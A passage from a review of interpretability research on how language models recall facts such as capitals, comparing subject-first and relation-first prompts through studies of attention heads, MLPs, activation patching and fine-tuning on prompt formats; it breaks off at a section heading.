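The relation's effect still appeared before the subject's, but the gap was smaller. Wang and colleagues describe the stages as less obvious than before in the text, but call them obvious in the caption of the accompanying figure. The text is more specific and includes an explanation for the smaller gap, so it is probably what they intended.

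They attribute the smaller gap to a position bias described by Geva and colleagues. That bias can't account for the gap, because the three templates begin with "Given", "If" and "Tell", never with the subject or the relation.

This could happen because the relation affects the subject's state. In "Tell me that the capital of France is", noise on "capital" also alters the state at "France", because that position attends to "capital". Restoring the final position's state at layer 10 removes the noise's effect there up to that point, but later layers still draw on the altered state at "France". The relation's effect would therefore look weaker in the early layers. In the subject-first template, noise on "capital" leaves the state at "France" unchanged, so an early restoration repairs more.

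The templates also differ in unrelated ways. "France" is seven tokens before the final position in the subject-first template but only four and one in the other two, and the shorter distance might let its information arrive earlier. The subject-first template also refers to the subject again with "this country". A fair comparison would keep the distance and the ending the same across templates.

In relation-first prompts such as "The capital of France is", the relation still starts to control the output in earlier layers than the subject does. Agarwal found that control from the final position starts in the middle layers for the relation and only in the late layers for the subject.

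### How much processing the subject needs

Hochman and colleagues studied what has to happen at the subject and included a small comparison of the two orders. Their first step, called locking, freezes the subject's state, as described earlier, to find the first layer from which the frozen state still gives the right answer, such as "German" for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

Their second step looks for the layers that the subject must pass through before that point. In their example, locking works from layer 9. They send Merkel's embedding directly to a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with activations from a prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". A jump to layer 5 is too long, because the model then answers "English". A jump to layer 4 preserves "German", so they add layer 4 to the path. They then continue from the output of layer 4 and jump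 to layer 8. No information about Merkel can reach other tokens from the skipped layers, because those layers contain only information about Gates.

Hochman and colleagues looked for alternative paths by continuing the search past the layer where locking first works. These paths ended at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen, but the depth depends partly on the method. The search always takes the longest jump that works, which favors late layers. When the skipped layers received Merkel's own earlier state instead of activations from the Gates prompt, the paths ended even later, at layers 17.7 and 20.9.

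This redundancy makes it harder to compare word orders. Even if a model used different layers to recall the same fact in two prompts, each set of layers might be able to handle both prompts.

To compare word orders, Hochman and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the prompts and looked at relations with at least 50 prompts in total. In Llama, the paths ended in later layers when the subject came first, but there was no such difference in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues had few subject-first prompts and don't claim a clear trend.

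A larger sample might confirm the difference in Llama, but its meaning would still be unclear, because we can't tell from where the path ends what the model has computed there. The subject might need more processing when it comes first, because the model has to prepare for any relation that could follow. It might equally need more when it comes second, because the model could then add an extraction step at the subject.

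Successful locking also doesn't show that the subject's state contains the answer. Hochman and colleagues treat the attribute as available at this point, but locking fixes only the state at the subject's position. If they lock Merkel's state at layer 5 of 32, the remaining layers can still compute her language at the final position. Locking would succeed whether the locked state contains "German" or only identifies Merkel well enough for a later head or MLP to supply "German".

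Some of their other results suggest that information moves from the subject to other positions before the subject's state is complete. They gave the later layers the final state of a path but replaced all earlier subject states with those from the other prompt. Llama then failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%, so other positions must have depended on something in the earlier states. In about 15% of all paths, this transfer had to start in layer 0, where attention can read only the embeddings of the name. Those embeddings contain few attributes, so the information transferred at that point is probably closer to the subject's identity than to the answer.

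Hochman and colleagues also tested for identity directly, by inserting the subject's state into an unrelated prompt and checking whether the model produced the subject's full name. This worked along only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The test is strict, since a state could distinguish Merkel from other people without enabling the model to produce her full name. These low rates give little support to the idea that the state mainly carries identity, but they don't show that it contains the attribute.

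### What the model computes after the subject

In subject-first prompts, the relation word follows the subject, so the model can start combining the two at the relation word, which it can't do in relation-first prompts. Yu and colleagues examined this with a method they call logit flow, which measures how much small parts of each sublayer raise the answer's score, either directly or by activating later parts, and adds up the contributions for every layer and position. They applied it to 889 prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" in Llama 2 7B. Important contributions came from lower layers at the subject and from deeper layers at the relation word and the final position. At the last two positions, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong parent grew sharply after layers 19 and 20. The relation word appeared less important under activation patching than under logit flow.

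Errors on two-step prompts show that the model can store an answer at the relation word. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the state at "mother" is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", because "spouse" comes later. On 568 two-step prompts about people, the model gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and the answer to the first step, here Mozart's mother, 42.4% of the time. The first relation word also had more influence when the model made this error. In Llama 3.1 8B, its importance, measured by patching, was 18.0% for these errors and 5.0% for correct answers. The model seems to work out who Mozart's mother is at the word "mother" and then sometimes gives her name as the final answer.

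"The mother of Mozart is" has no relation word after the subject, so this processing would have to happen at "Mozart" or at "is". Yu and colleagues analyzed only subject-first prompts, so their results don't show which. However, they say that models answer two-step prompts more accurately in the form "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is", where the subject's position can attend to both relations.

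### What earlier words change at the subject

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) describes subject enrichment as depending mainly on the name and less on the words before it. If so, putting the relation first would change little about how the model processes the subject. But an experiment with dates shows that earlier words can affect this processing considerably.

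Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on the year. Blocking attention from the subject to the year lowered the probability of the right answer, mainly in the early to middle layers. They also took the state at the subject's last token from a prompt with one year and inserted it into the same prompt with another year. Inserting the state from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt raises the probability of Real Madrid relative to Juventus and has little effect on Ronaldo's other clubs.

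The year had changed what the state contained about Ronaldo in particular. Niwa and colleagues estimated a general signal for 2010 from other subjects, and it reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. But information from the year also reached the final position directly. The share of the year's effect that went through the subject was 64–75% for political and other offices, but only 20–46% for sports teams. So even when a condition comes before the subject, the model may apply much of it later.

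In these prompts, the relation follows the subject. Changing the relation had a much larger effect than changing the year on which heads at the final position read the subject. When Niwa and colleagues removed what the most relation-sensitive heads had read from the subject, the top answer changed in 52–67% of prompts. Removing the same number of comparable heads changed it in only 8–12%. So within a single prompt, the year changed the content of the subject's state, while the relation changed how the heads read it, much as a query would.

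Niwa and colleagues tested prompts that put a year, rather than a relation, before the subject. They could not test the opposite order because "Cristiano Ronaldo in 2010 played for" is unusual English, and the odd wording might explain a different result. Subject and relation are easier to reverse, since "France's capital is" and "The capital of France is" are both natural. These two phrasings still differ in grammar as well as order, and Niwa and colleagues suggest testing word order in a language where both orders are natural.

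Fierro and colleagues provide evidence that putting the relation before the subject does not limit the subject's state to one attribute. They took the final position's state from prompts such as "The capital of France is" and inserted it into prompts such as "The language spoken in Germany is". Across a range of middle layers, this could make the model answer "Berlin". The inserted state supplied the request for a capital, and the second prompt supplied the country. The state at "Germany" had formed after the word "language", but later layers could still use it to find the capital.

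They also inserted states from subject-first prompts into relation-first ones, for example from "France's capital is" into the Spanish "La capital de Alemania es". The model often gave Germany's capital in English, so a request from one word order can work in the other. Their results combine templates with different word orders, so we can't tell how often this happens when the relation comes first in both prompts. The word "language" may make "German" more prominent at "Germany", but in these cases the model still had what it needed to answer "Berlin".

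## When the answer is computed after the subject position

In "argument passing", the relation acts as a function and the subject as its argument, so get_capital(France) returns Paris. Attention heads pass the country's identity to the final position, and later layers apply the function there. Geva and colleagues' results did not rule out this route, since MLPs at the final position sometimes promoted the answer.

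### The country appears before its capital

The idea goes back to Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. Their prompts used the question-answer format, with one answered question, for example about France, followed by a second question such as "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They projected the state at the final position onto the vocabulary after every layer. In GPT-2 Medium, whose layers run from 0 to 23, the top token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward. In most of the models they tested, which ranged from GPT-2 Small to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, the country appeared before the capital.

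The country did not become the top token when the model could copy the answer from the prompt. With "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" earlier in the prompt, "Warsaw" was the top token from layer 16. Late MLPs also mattered much less in such cases. In a related task, BLOOM had to change "brown" to "Brown", and removing 24 MLP sublayers reduced its accuracy to 1%. The same removal lowered accuracy by only 17% when the model could copy "brown" unchanged.

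A high rank for "Poland" does not prove that later layers use it to find "Warsaw". Without the worked example, GPT-2 Medium answers the question about Poland with a full sentence, so its next token is "The", but "Poland" is still the top token in layers 18 to 22. Merullo and colleagues interpret this as the same process, but the heads may be copying a name that is likely to come up again in the sentence.

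Their stronger evidence is an intervention. They saved the output of the layer 19 MLP for the Poland question and used it to replace the MLP outputs in about the last six layers while the model processed unrelated text. One example was "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to third, and it became the top token in 21.3% of cases. The vector that helped produce "Warsaw" for Poland could therefore also produce "Beijing" for China. However, it had no real effect for about 37% of countries, and the result for capitals was weaker in GPT-J.

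### Heads that pass the name

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for which components move the country and which turn it into the capital. Their main experiments use GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The 225 relation-first prompts combine 15 countries with 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". At the final position, the country becomes noticeable in layer 9, and the capital overtakes it in layer 10.

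To find the heads responsible, Lv and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over all the prompts, which removes the country's identity, and measured the direct effect on the capital's score. L9H8 (head 8 in layer 9) and L10H0 had the largest effects. Both attend mainly to the country. The more they attend to it, the more strongly their output points toward the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. The researchers also found heads in OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B that pass on the country's name.

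L9H8 also seems to store country-capital pairs in its own weights, so its output can contain both "France" and "Paris". When Lv and colleagues applied the head's fixed matrix to the state at the country and projected the result onto the vocabulary, correct capitals were among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's embedding, before any layer had added information to it. L10H0 does not have this ability. It is active in many other tasks, and Lv and colleagues say it amplifies an answer that is already prominent.

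The capital finally overtakes the country in the MLP of layer 10. Projecting that MLP's output on its own reveals neither of them, so Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output at the final position as

m ≈ b + w_r · r + Σ_h w_h · a_h

where r is the state entering the layer, a_h is the output of head h in that layer, the w's are fixed numbers and b is a fixed vector. They then looked at b in the plane that contains the output directions of the country and the capital. In layer 10, it pointed almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. The highest values in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large were 0.66 and 0.82.

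Late MLPs don't always do this. For a prompt about England in OPT-1.3B, the fixed vector of one late MLP pointed from "England" toward "not" (0.778) far more than toward "London" (0.1). "Not" is a safe continuation of "The capital of England is". Lv and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine such MLPs case by case.

### What a fixed vector cannot supply

The vector b is the same for every country, and so is the vector that Merullo and colleagues took from a prompt about Poland and added to one about China. Adding a fixed vector can raise the scores of capitals and lower those of countries, but it can't favor Paris in one prompt and Tokyo in another. The invented scores below show what else the model needs to complete "The capital of France is".

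| | France | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the heads have written | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Added by a late MLP | −2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The MLP makes the model switch its prediction from the country to a capital. The information that Paris is France's capital is in the 1.5-point lead Paris already had, without which Paris and Tokyo would tie.

They could come from a head that writes the capital itself, as L9H8 seems to. They could also arise because the output directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so anything that raises "France" also raises "Paris" a little. The comparison with word2vec in Merullo and colleagues' title points to the second explanation. Word2vec, an older method, gives each word a single fixed vector. Adding the difference between the vectors for Warsaw and Poland to the vector for China gives a vector close to the one for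 Beijing.

Their results suggest that the model had some information about the capital before the switch, since the correct capital already ranked about tenth in the nonsense text before they inserted the vector. For Armenia, the vector produced Vienna, the wrong capital. One saved vector replaced the output of every late MLP, so those MLPs could not have looked up each country's capital. They behaved much like the MLPs that Chughtai and colleagues describe, which raise the scores of many answers of the requested type.

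Lv and colleagues' formula has no lookup for individual countries either. It only rescales what is already at the final position and adds a fixed vector. When they replaced the real MLPs in every layer with this formula, the capital's average score changed by only 0.07, from about 13. In GPT-2 Small, at least for these 15 well-known capitals, the late MLPs probably do not store the country-capital pairs. They seem to complete an answer that attention has partly supplied, which makes this a mixture of argument passing and extraction.

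### Telling the two routes apart

Suppose a head in the middle layers attends from "is" to "France" in "The capital of France is". The head might extract Paris from the enriched state at "France", or it might pass on only the country's name, and a later MLP would then look up the capital. Three experiments should give different results in these two cases.

| Experiment | The head reads the capital | The head passes only the name |
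|---|---|---|
| Project the head's output onto the vocabulary | "Paris" ranks high | "France" ranks high and "Paris" does not |
| Patch an early-layer state of "France" into the subject position, where the head reads it | The model loses "Paris", which the early state does not yet contain | The model still answers "Paris", because the early state identifies France |
| Remove the MLPs that follow the head at the final position | "Paris" remains prominent | The model falls back to "France" |

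The patch has to come from an earlier layer at the same subject, because a state from the prompt about Japan's capital would produce "Tokyo" by either route.

Attention head L9H8 shows why no single experiment is enough. Its output points toward the country's name, but its matrix also produces capitals, some of them from the country's plain embedding. The model might therefore still answer "Paris" after the patch, even if no later MLP looked it up. That result would show that the model doesn't need an enriched subject, but not that the head passes only a name. Enrichment clearly matters for many of Geva and colleagues' prompts, though, because a similar patch impaired extraction there.

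The results of removing late MLPs are also hard to interpret. In the invented example, removing the MLP leaves "France" on top, although the heads had already put Paris ahead of Tokyo. Researchers should therefore compare Paris with other capitals as well as with France. If a late MLP looks up the capital, removing it should also end Paris's lead over Tokyo, except for any part of that lead that comes from similar output directions.

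Last-layer MLPs need separate treatment because some suppress correct answers. Lv and colleagues counteracted this suppression in GPT-2 Small by changing what the last layer's heads attend to and subtracting the fixed vector of its MLP. This raised the capital's average probability from 5.53% to 25.93%. Removing all the late MLPs at once would mix this gain with any loss from removing the MLPs in earlier layers.

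A head can still supply the capital in the question-answer format. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) put a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" before the question about Poland. They found a head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b that favored "Warsaw" over "London". Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 cut the share of true capitals from 43% to 4% and raised the share of false ones from 26% to 86%. One head can therefore largely control the outcome, but the experiment doesn't measure how much it normally contributes, because the negative factor reverses the head's effect.

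### The same capitals in both word orders

Lv and colleagues' main prompts put the relation before the subject, while most of the evidence for summing attributes comes from prompts that put the subject first. This difference in word order might explain why researchers find different routes to the answer. Lv and colleagues tested this by changing "the capital of France is" to "France's capital is" while keeping the model, countries and opening phrases the same.

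| GPT-2 Small | "…the capital of France is" | "…France's capital is" |
|---|---|---|
| Main heads that pass the country | L9H8, L10H0 | L9H8, L10H0 |
| Layer where the country becomes noticeable | 9 | 9 |
| Layer where the capital overtakes it | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of the country at layer 9 | up to 50% | about 5% |
| Similarity of b to the country-to-capital direction | 0.946 | 0.944 |

The route barely changes, and the large difference in the country's probability seems to reflect uncertainty about what kind of word should come next. In the subject-first prompts, the top token at layer 9 was almost always "located", as in "France's capital is located in". The difference disappeared when Lv and colleagues put one or two completed examples before the prompt.

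Two heads became more important when the subject came first. One of them, L7H8, attends to "capital". Lv and colleagues think it helps establish the task, but in "France's capital is" the state at "capital" can also contain information about France, so the head could carry some of that information too. Patching in the state at "capital" from a prompt about a different country would test this.

Of the comparisons so far, this one comes closest to changing only the order. The opening phrase keeps both the subject and the relation out of the first position, and both versions end in "is". The grammar and the distance from the country to the final position still change. Wang and colleagues' templates differed more in wording, and both Geva and colleagues and Hochman and colleagues used different facts in their two groups of prompts.

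Lv and colleagues also used subject-first prompts such as "Firefox is developed by". L10H0 was active on these prompts but L9H8 was not, and the answer emerged earlier, in layer 8. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of word order, because the relation and the subjects changed too.

The result for capitals comes from testing one small model on cloze prompts about 15 countries. The same comparison could be made in the question-answer format with "What is France's capital?" and "What is the capital of France?", but none of these studies included it. In GPT-2 Small, at least, word order does not determine whether attention heads pass the country's name.

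### Model family and the length of the subject

Studies also differ in the models they use. Choe and colleagues tested 17 models and found that early attention at the last subject position plays a larger role in Qwen-based models. This finding is about how these models build the subject's state. It doesn't show whether they later read an attribute from that state or only pass the name on.

How much attention appears to matter also depends on the test. Choe and colleagues added noise to the subject and then restored single activations. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, restoring the output of early attention at the last subject position recovered much of the answer's probability. They then restored the subject's state but kept either attention or the MLP corrupted in the layer where that module's effect was most concentrated. Keeping attention corrupted reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for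 the MLP. Early attention therefore seems able to restore the answer, but recall hardly depends on attention in that particular layer. Choe and colleagues suggest that the information can take other paths through attention.

They put more weight on a third test, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many tokens related to the subject remained. Blocking early attention caused a large drop in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B. Results for one Qwen-based DeepSeek model were inconsistent, so a model's family only roughly predicts the effect. MLP width, the number or type of attention heads, and vocabulary size did not explain the pattern either.

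The length of the subject may also matter. Merullo and colleagues suggest that heads copy a plain name when the model could not enrich the subject. Countries often have one-token names, whereas many subjects in CounterFact have several tokens. Choe and colleagues repeated their restoration test on 100 prompts with one-token subjects. Early attention remained important in the Qwen-based models, and in all four models they tested, the token right after the subject became more important than in the original test. Choe and colleagues propose that a single token gives the model too little room to gather facts about the subject, so it gathers more of them at the next token.

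In "France's capital is", the token after the subject is part of the wording of the relation, and a larger effect there would support their explanation. In "The capital of France is", that token is also the final position, where the model has to produce the answer anyway. Adding a phrase after the subject, as in "The capital of France, as we all know, is", would separate the two positions.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

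A model can also answer correctly without remembering the fact. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) developed PRISM, a method for separating such cases from factual recall. All their prompts put the subject first, so word order cannot explain the differences they found.

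A prediction counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and as a guess if it appeared for only one. The heuristic examples were confident predictions that matched a known bias and concerned invented people, about whom the model could not have memorized anything. The exact recall examples were confident, correct predictions about well-known subjects, with no sign of such a bias. Another set contained ordinary text in which the next word was not a fact.

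In GPT-2 XL, MLPs in the middle layers at the last subject position had the largest effect on exact recall, while MLPs in late layers at the final position were decisive for guesses. Heuristic answers also seemed to come from MLPs at the final position, although restoring single states showed no clear peak for them. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the prediction's probability by about 80% for exact recall but only 40% for guesses.

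An average over many prompts can hide these differences. When Saynova and colleagues combined roughly equal numbers of recalled facts, heuristic answers and guesses, the result still looked like exact recall. They also judged that 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts Geva and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL probably allowed heuristics. Another check found 365 prompts with subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized the fact. Some of the answers that Geva and colleagues traced to MLPs may therefore have been guesses or heuristics.

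This is an unlikely explanation for the results on France, Japan and the other countries that Lv and colleagues used, since their capitals are among the best-known facts in any training set. Late MLPs can also affect a guess without argument passing, for example by raising the scores of cities in general. The filters for heuristics also missed some cases, and the results within each group varied with the prediction's probability.

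### One answer or several

In the same question-answer format, Merullo and colleagues found that the subject's name became the top-ranked token before the answer did for capitals, but not for a country's official language, a person's nationality or the kind of animal something is. GPT-2 Medium answered the questions about languages and nationalities correctly more than 70% of the time, so a lack of factual knowledge can't explain the missing step. Merullo and colleagues suggest that models use argument passing only for one-to-one relations, in which each subject has its own answer. Official language isn't one-to-one, for example, because many countries share the same one.

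Capitals were the only one-to-one relation in the experiments that involved a fact about the world. The others changed the form of a word, such as "become" to "becomes", and even among these the pattern was mostly absent for noun plurals. Capitals may differ from languages and nationalities in some way other than being one-to-one.

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found a similar route for relations with several answers. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three movies with an actor, using prompts such as "List three cities from China:". They analyzed only the lists with three correct answers.

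In the middle layers, attention mainly raises the score of the subject's name at the final position. MLPs in the middle and later layers then raise the scores of all three answers, including any that the model has already given. From about layer 28, attention lowers the scores of the earlier answers, and the MLPs strengthen this effect. After "1. Beijing", for example, the model first raises the scores of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and then lowers the score of Beijing.

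To check that the MLPs use the subject, Yan and Jia blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens. The MLPs then contributed less to the answers' scores. This fits argument passing, but it would also fit if attention brought weak signals for the answers along with the name. Yan and Jia acknowledge that they cannot easily tell where a model recalls an answer and where it only amplifies one already present.

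Such signals were clearest for cities, where attention to the country also raised the answers directly, especially in layer 25. For songs and movies, attention mostly copied the name. Artists and actors usually have longer names than countries, so these results don't support the idea that models pass on the name mainly when the subject is short.

Word order varied little in these experiments, because each prompt asked for cities, songs or movies before naming the subject. Yan and Jia used only one template for each model and dataset, and note that other wordings might give different results. Their models are also much larger and newer than GPT-2 Medium, and both were trained to follow instructions. A direct test would ask one model for a country's capital, its official language and three of its cities, and compare how strongly attention copies the country's name each time.

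## How the words just before the answer control recall

The studies so far mostly traced facts that a model could already recall. But a model can recall a fact easily in one prompt format and fail to recall it in another. The model may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may have learned the fact well without learning how to retrieve it from the second kind of prompt. Jang and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

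### Learning the format before the fact

The experiments used fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on new text. Most of the results come from Pythia-410M, a small model with 24 layers, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals.

In the first stage, two copies of the model learned 1,000 of these pairs. The statement-only model saw them only in the form "The capital of X is Y." The five-format model saw them in that form and in four others:

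- "Capital of X: Y."
- "Q: What is the capital of X? A: Y."
- "Name the capital of X: Y."
- a short dialogue in which a user asks the question and an assistant answers it

In the second stage, both copies learned the other 1,000 pairs from identical text, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Each pair appeared about eleven times, scattered among sentences from Wikipedia. Any difference in how the two copies retrieve these facts must therefore come from the first stage. Jang and colleagues tested 300 of these pairs in eight prompt formats, seven of which neither copy had seen in training. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over eight training runs.

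| Prompt | Word order | Statement-only model | Five-format model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | relation first | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | relation first | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | relation first | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| The capital city of X is | relation first | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| X's capital is | subject first | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | relation first | 0.024 | 0.993 |
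| - Capital of X: | relation first | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| X capital: | subject first | 0.000 | 0.227 |

Both models learned the new facts almost perfectly in the format of the training sentence. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", the five-format model gave the right capital 97.7% of the time, but the statement-only model never did, even with four times as much training in the second stage.

The five-format model hadn't seen "- Capital of X:" either, but it had seen "Capital of X: Y.", which lacks only the dash. "The capital of X:" is similarly close to "Name the capital of X:". The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a familiar format to new facts, but weaker evidence about whether practice with one format helps with a very different one.

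The facts in the first stage didn't have to be correct, or even about capitals. When Jang and colleagues gave every country another country's capital in that stage, the model still reached an accuracy of 0.639 on "- Capital of X:" for the new pairs. When the first stage was about currencies, it reached 0.900. Writing some of the new facts in the five formats during the second stage also helped. With 1% of them written this way, accuracy on the rest rose from zero to 0.122, and with 20% it rose to 0.744.

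### Word order or final words?

The statement-only model learned each new capital from a relation-first sentence and then almost always failed on "X's capital is". The causal mask may explain why. In the training sentence, "capital" always came before X, so the model could learn to produce the capital's name at X in response to that word. In "X's capital is", the word comes after X, so the mask prevents it from affecting the model's state at X.

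But the subject-first prompts also share fewer final words with the training sentence. To study the effect of these words, Jang and colleagues tested the statement-only model on sixteen prompts and counted how many words at the end of each match the end of "The capital of X is", with the name X counted as one word. For example, "The capital in X is" shares two words, "X is", because "in" does not match "of".

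| Shared final words | Prompts with the word "capital" | Prompts that replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | - Capital of X: (0.000) | |
| 1 | X's capital is (0.039); For X, the capital is (0.022); X's capital city is (0.002) | |
| 2 | The capital in X is (0.891); The capital city for X is (0.546) | The seat of government for X is (0.164); The chief city in X is (0.085) |
| 3 | - Capital of X is (0.948); The capital city of X is (0.885) | The seat of government of X is (0.359); The main city of X is (0.187) |
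| 4 | Indeed, the capital of X is (0.995); So the capital of X is (0.992); I know that the capital of X is (0.987); The city that is the capital of X is (0.895) | |

Average accuracy rises with the number of shared words, from 0.02 with one to 0.42 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.97 with four. The final words matter even when the order stays the same. Changing the colon in "- Capital of X:" to "is" raises accuracy from 0.000 to 0.948, although both prompts put the relation first.

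The table doesn't show whether word order also matters, because all three prompts with one shared word put the subject first and every prompt with two or more puts the relation first. This is hard to avoid with this training sentence, since a prompt that shares two words ends in "X is" and leaves no room for "capital" after X. Among the prompts that contain "capital", the largest rise is from 0.02 to 0.72, between one and two shared words. The order changes at the same point, so it could account for some of the rise.

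A prompt such as "The capital of X, of course, is" would help separate the effect of word order from that of the final words. It puts the relation first, and its ending shares only "is" with the ending of "X's capital is". If the model failed on both prompts equally badly, the final words would be enough to explain the possessive result. If the model mostly succeeded on the new prompt, word order would be the more likely cause.

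The same difficulty arises with the five-format model. It did poorly on only two prompts, "X's capital is" and "X capital:". Jang and colleagues point out that neither shares a pair of neighboring tokens with any format from the first stage. These are also the only two of the eight prompts that put the subject first, while all five training formats put the relation first. Adding "X's capital is Y." to the first stage would show whether the model can learn this order as easily as it learns to answer after a colon. Jang and colleagues wrote some of the facts this way in one control condition, but they scored only the two colon prompts "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:".

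### Swapping the state before the answer

Text far from the answer had little influence. Adding a 30-token passage on an unrelated subject before the prompt didn't change which formats worked. Jang and colleagues therefore looked at the context state, the hidden state at the final position, just before the model produces the answer.

They used activation patching on the statement-only model. While it processed "- Capital of X:", they replaced the context state in an early layer with the one from "The capital of X is", which raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on "The capital of X is" from 0.997 to 0.023. Patching in a random state of the same size did not restore any accuracy.

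The replacement could also come from a prompt about something else. The next table shows accuracy on "- Capital of X:" for several sources and layers. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

| Source of the context state | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.779 |
| The same prompt about another country | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.951 | 0.701 |
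| The currency of X is | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| The weather today is | 0.948 | 0.895 | 0.734 | 0.018 |

At layer 0, the context state is only the embedding of the last token, so the swap just changes the colon to "is". Much of the effect in the early layers therefore comes from that one word. By layer 6, the state from the weather prompt no longer helps, but states from prompts about a country still do. By then, the context state has gained something useful from the rest of the prompt that doesn't depend on which country the prompt names.

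When the context state is replaced with one from another country's prompt, the model still gives the capital of X. The context state in these layers therefore doesn't yet determine the subject, and later layers must get it from elsewhere in the prompt. This agrees with the evidence from pretrained models that information about the subject reaches the final position late. The result with the currency prompt is weaker evidence about the relation, because the model had never learned a currency for any of these countries and so had no competing answer to give.

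Jang and colleagues also tried the swap at the country's name, in layers 0 to 6, and accuracy stayed at zero. This suggests that the failure on "- Capital of X:" doesn't arise at the subject, which is unsurprising because X follows the word "capital" in both prompts and its state should be similar. However, it is unclear which state they swapped in, because the paper's appendix lists only source states from the final position. If they put one of those into the country's position, it would have overwritten the name, and the zero accuracy would be little evidence about where the failure arises.

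This null result doesn't apply to "X's capital is", because the state at X forms before the model reads "capital". One could take the state at X from "The capital of X is" and insert it at X in the possessive prompt. If the model then gave the right capital, word order would be a large part of the problem.

### One direction for "is" and the colon

Most of the repair in Pythia-410M comes from a single direction in the context state. Jang and colleagues computed it by subtracting the state after "The value of X:" from the state after "The value of X is" and averaging the difference over many countries. Neither prompt mentions capitals. Adding this direction to the context state raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921 on "- Capital of X:" and from 0.024 to 0.983 on "The capital of X:". Directions for capitals and for people's birth years worked almost equally well when the researchers swapped them.

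They also added the average difference between the context states of "The capital of X is" and "- Capital of X:", which restored accuracy to 0.945. When they removed the direction from this difference, accuracy fell to 0.010.

The direction captures what changes when a prompt ends in "is" instead of a colon. "X's capital is" already ends in "is", so it must fail for another reason. The context state might lack something else, or the problem might lie at an earlier position. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the context state doesn't explain every failure of recall.

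### Changing the state only during training

The context state also affects what a model learns. In another experiment, the statement-only model read the same sentences in the second stage, but just before each new capital, the researchers shifted its context state at layer 4 toward the state that another format would produce. For each sentence, they chose at random among the list format, the "Capital of X:" format, the question format and no shift. They calculated the shifts from the facts of the first stage, so the model never saw a new fact in any of these formats.

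After training, the researchers stopped shifting the state and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a format they had not used to calculate the shifts. Accuracy was 0.943, compared with 0.024 after ordinary training and 0.100 after random shifts of the same size. Recall from the training sentence stayed at 0.995. Writing 5% of the new facts in the five formats gave an accuracy of 0.718.

Ordinary training seems to tie the new capital to the context state that "The capital of X is" produces. If that state varies during training, the model can later produce the capital from a wider range of states. First-stage practice may have a similar effect. In the statement-only model, the context states of "The capital of X is" and "- Capital of X:" start out alike but become less similar in later layers, while in the five-format model they remain much more similar.

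### What Qwen does differently

Qwen2.5-1.5B depends much less on the exact ending of the prompt. The table compares it with Pythia-410M, with both trained only on statements.

| Test | Pythia-410M | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.603 |
| The same prompt with the direction added | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| The same prompt with the average difference added, minus the direction | 0.010 | 0.944 |
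| "The capital of X is" with the context state from "- Capital of X:" | 0.023 | 0.550 |
| "The capital of X:" after ordinary training | 0.024 | 0.482 |
| The same prompt after random shifts in training | 0.100 | 0.722 |
| The same prompt after targeted shifts in training | 0.943 | 0.993 |

Qwen can often answer after a colon without practice in the first stage, and it seems to have ways of doing so besides this direction. Even random shifts during training help it a lot, so part of the benefit for Qwen may come from variety itself.

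Size doesn't explain the difference. Pythia-1.4B has about as many parameters as Qwen but scored only 0.040 on "- Capital of X:", and the more recent Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.048. Jang and colleagues think the difference depends on what a model learned about a format in pretraining, the original training on a large body of text. They report results for "X's capital is" only for Pythia-410M, so we don't know whether Qwen also has trouble with subject-first prompts.

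### From statements to questions

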